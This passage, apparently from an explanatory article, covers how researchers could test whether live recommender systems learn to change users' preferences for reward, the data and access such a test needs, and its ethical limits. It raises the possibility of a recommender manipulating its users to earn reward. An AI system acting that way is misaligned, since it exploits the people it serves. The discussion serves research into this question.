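Outside researchers have not yet had enough access to test the incentive experimentally. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, so they relied on most participants to report which feed they had used. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling them. The researchers on the Chinese platform had detailed records of what each person received and played, but the company didn't tell them how large the boost was. A test would require records like these, the probability with which the system chose each item, the exact reward and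 horizon, and saved versions of the models. Researchers would also need permission to retrain a model and run it on real users.

Such an experiment might change people's preferences, which is an ethical problem if the preferences matter. A platform could begin with volunteers and tastes in music, where an unwanted change would do little harm. The result would show whether a live recommender can learn to influence its users for reward, but not how often this happens with political opinions.
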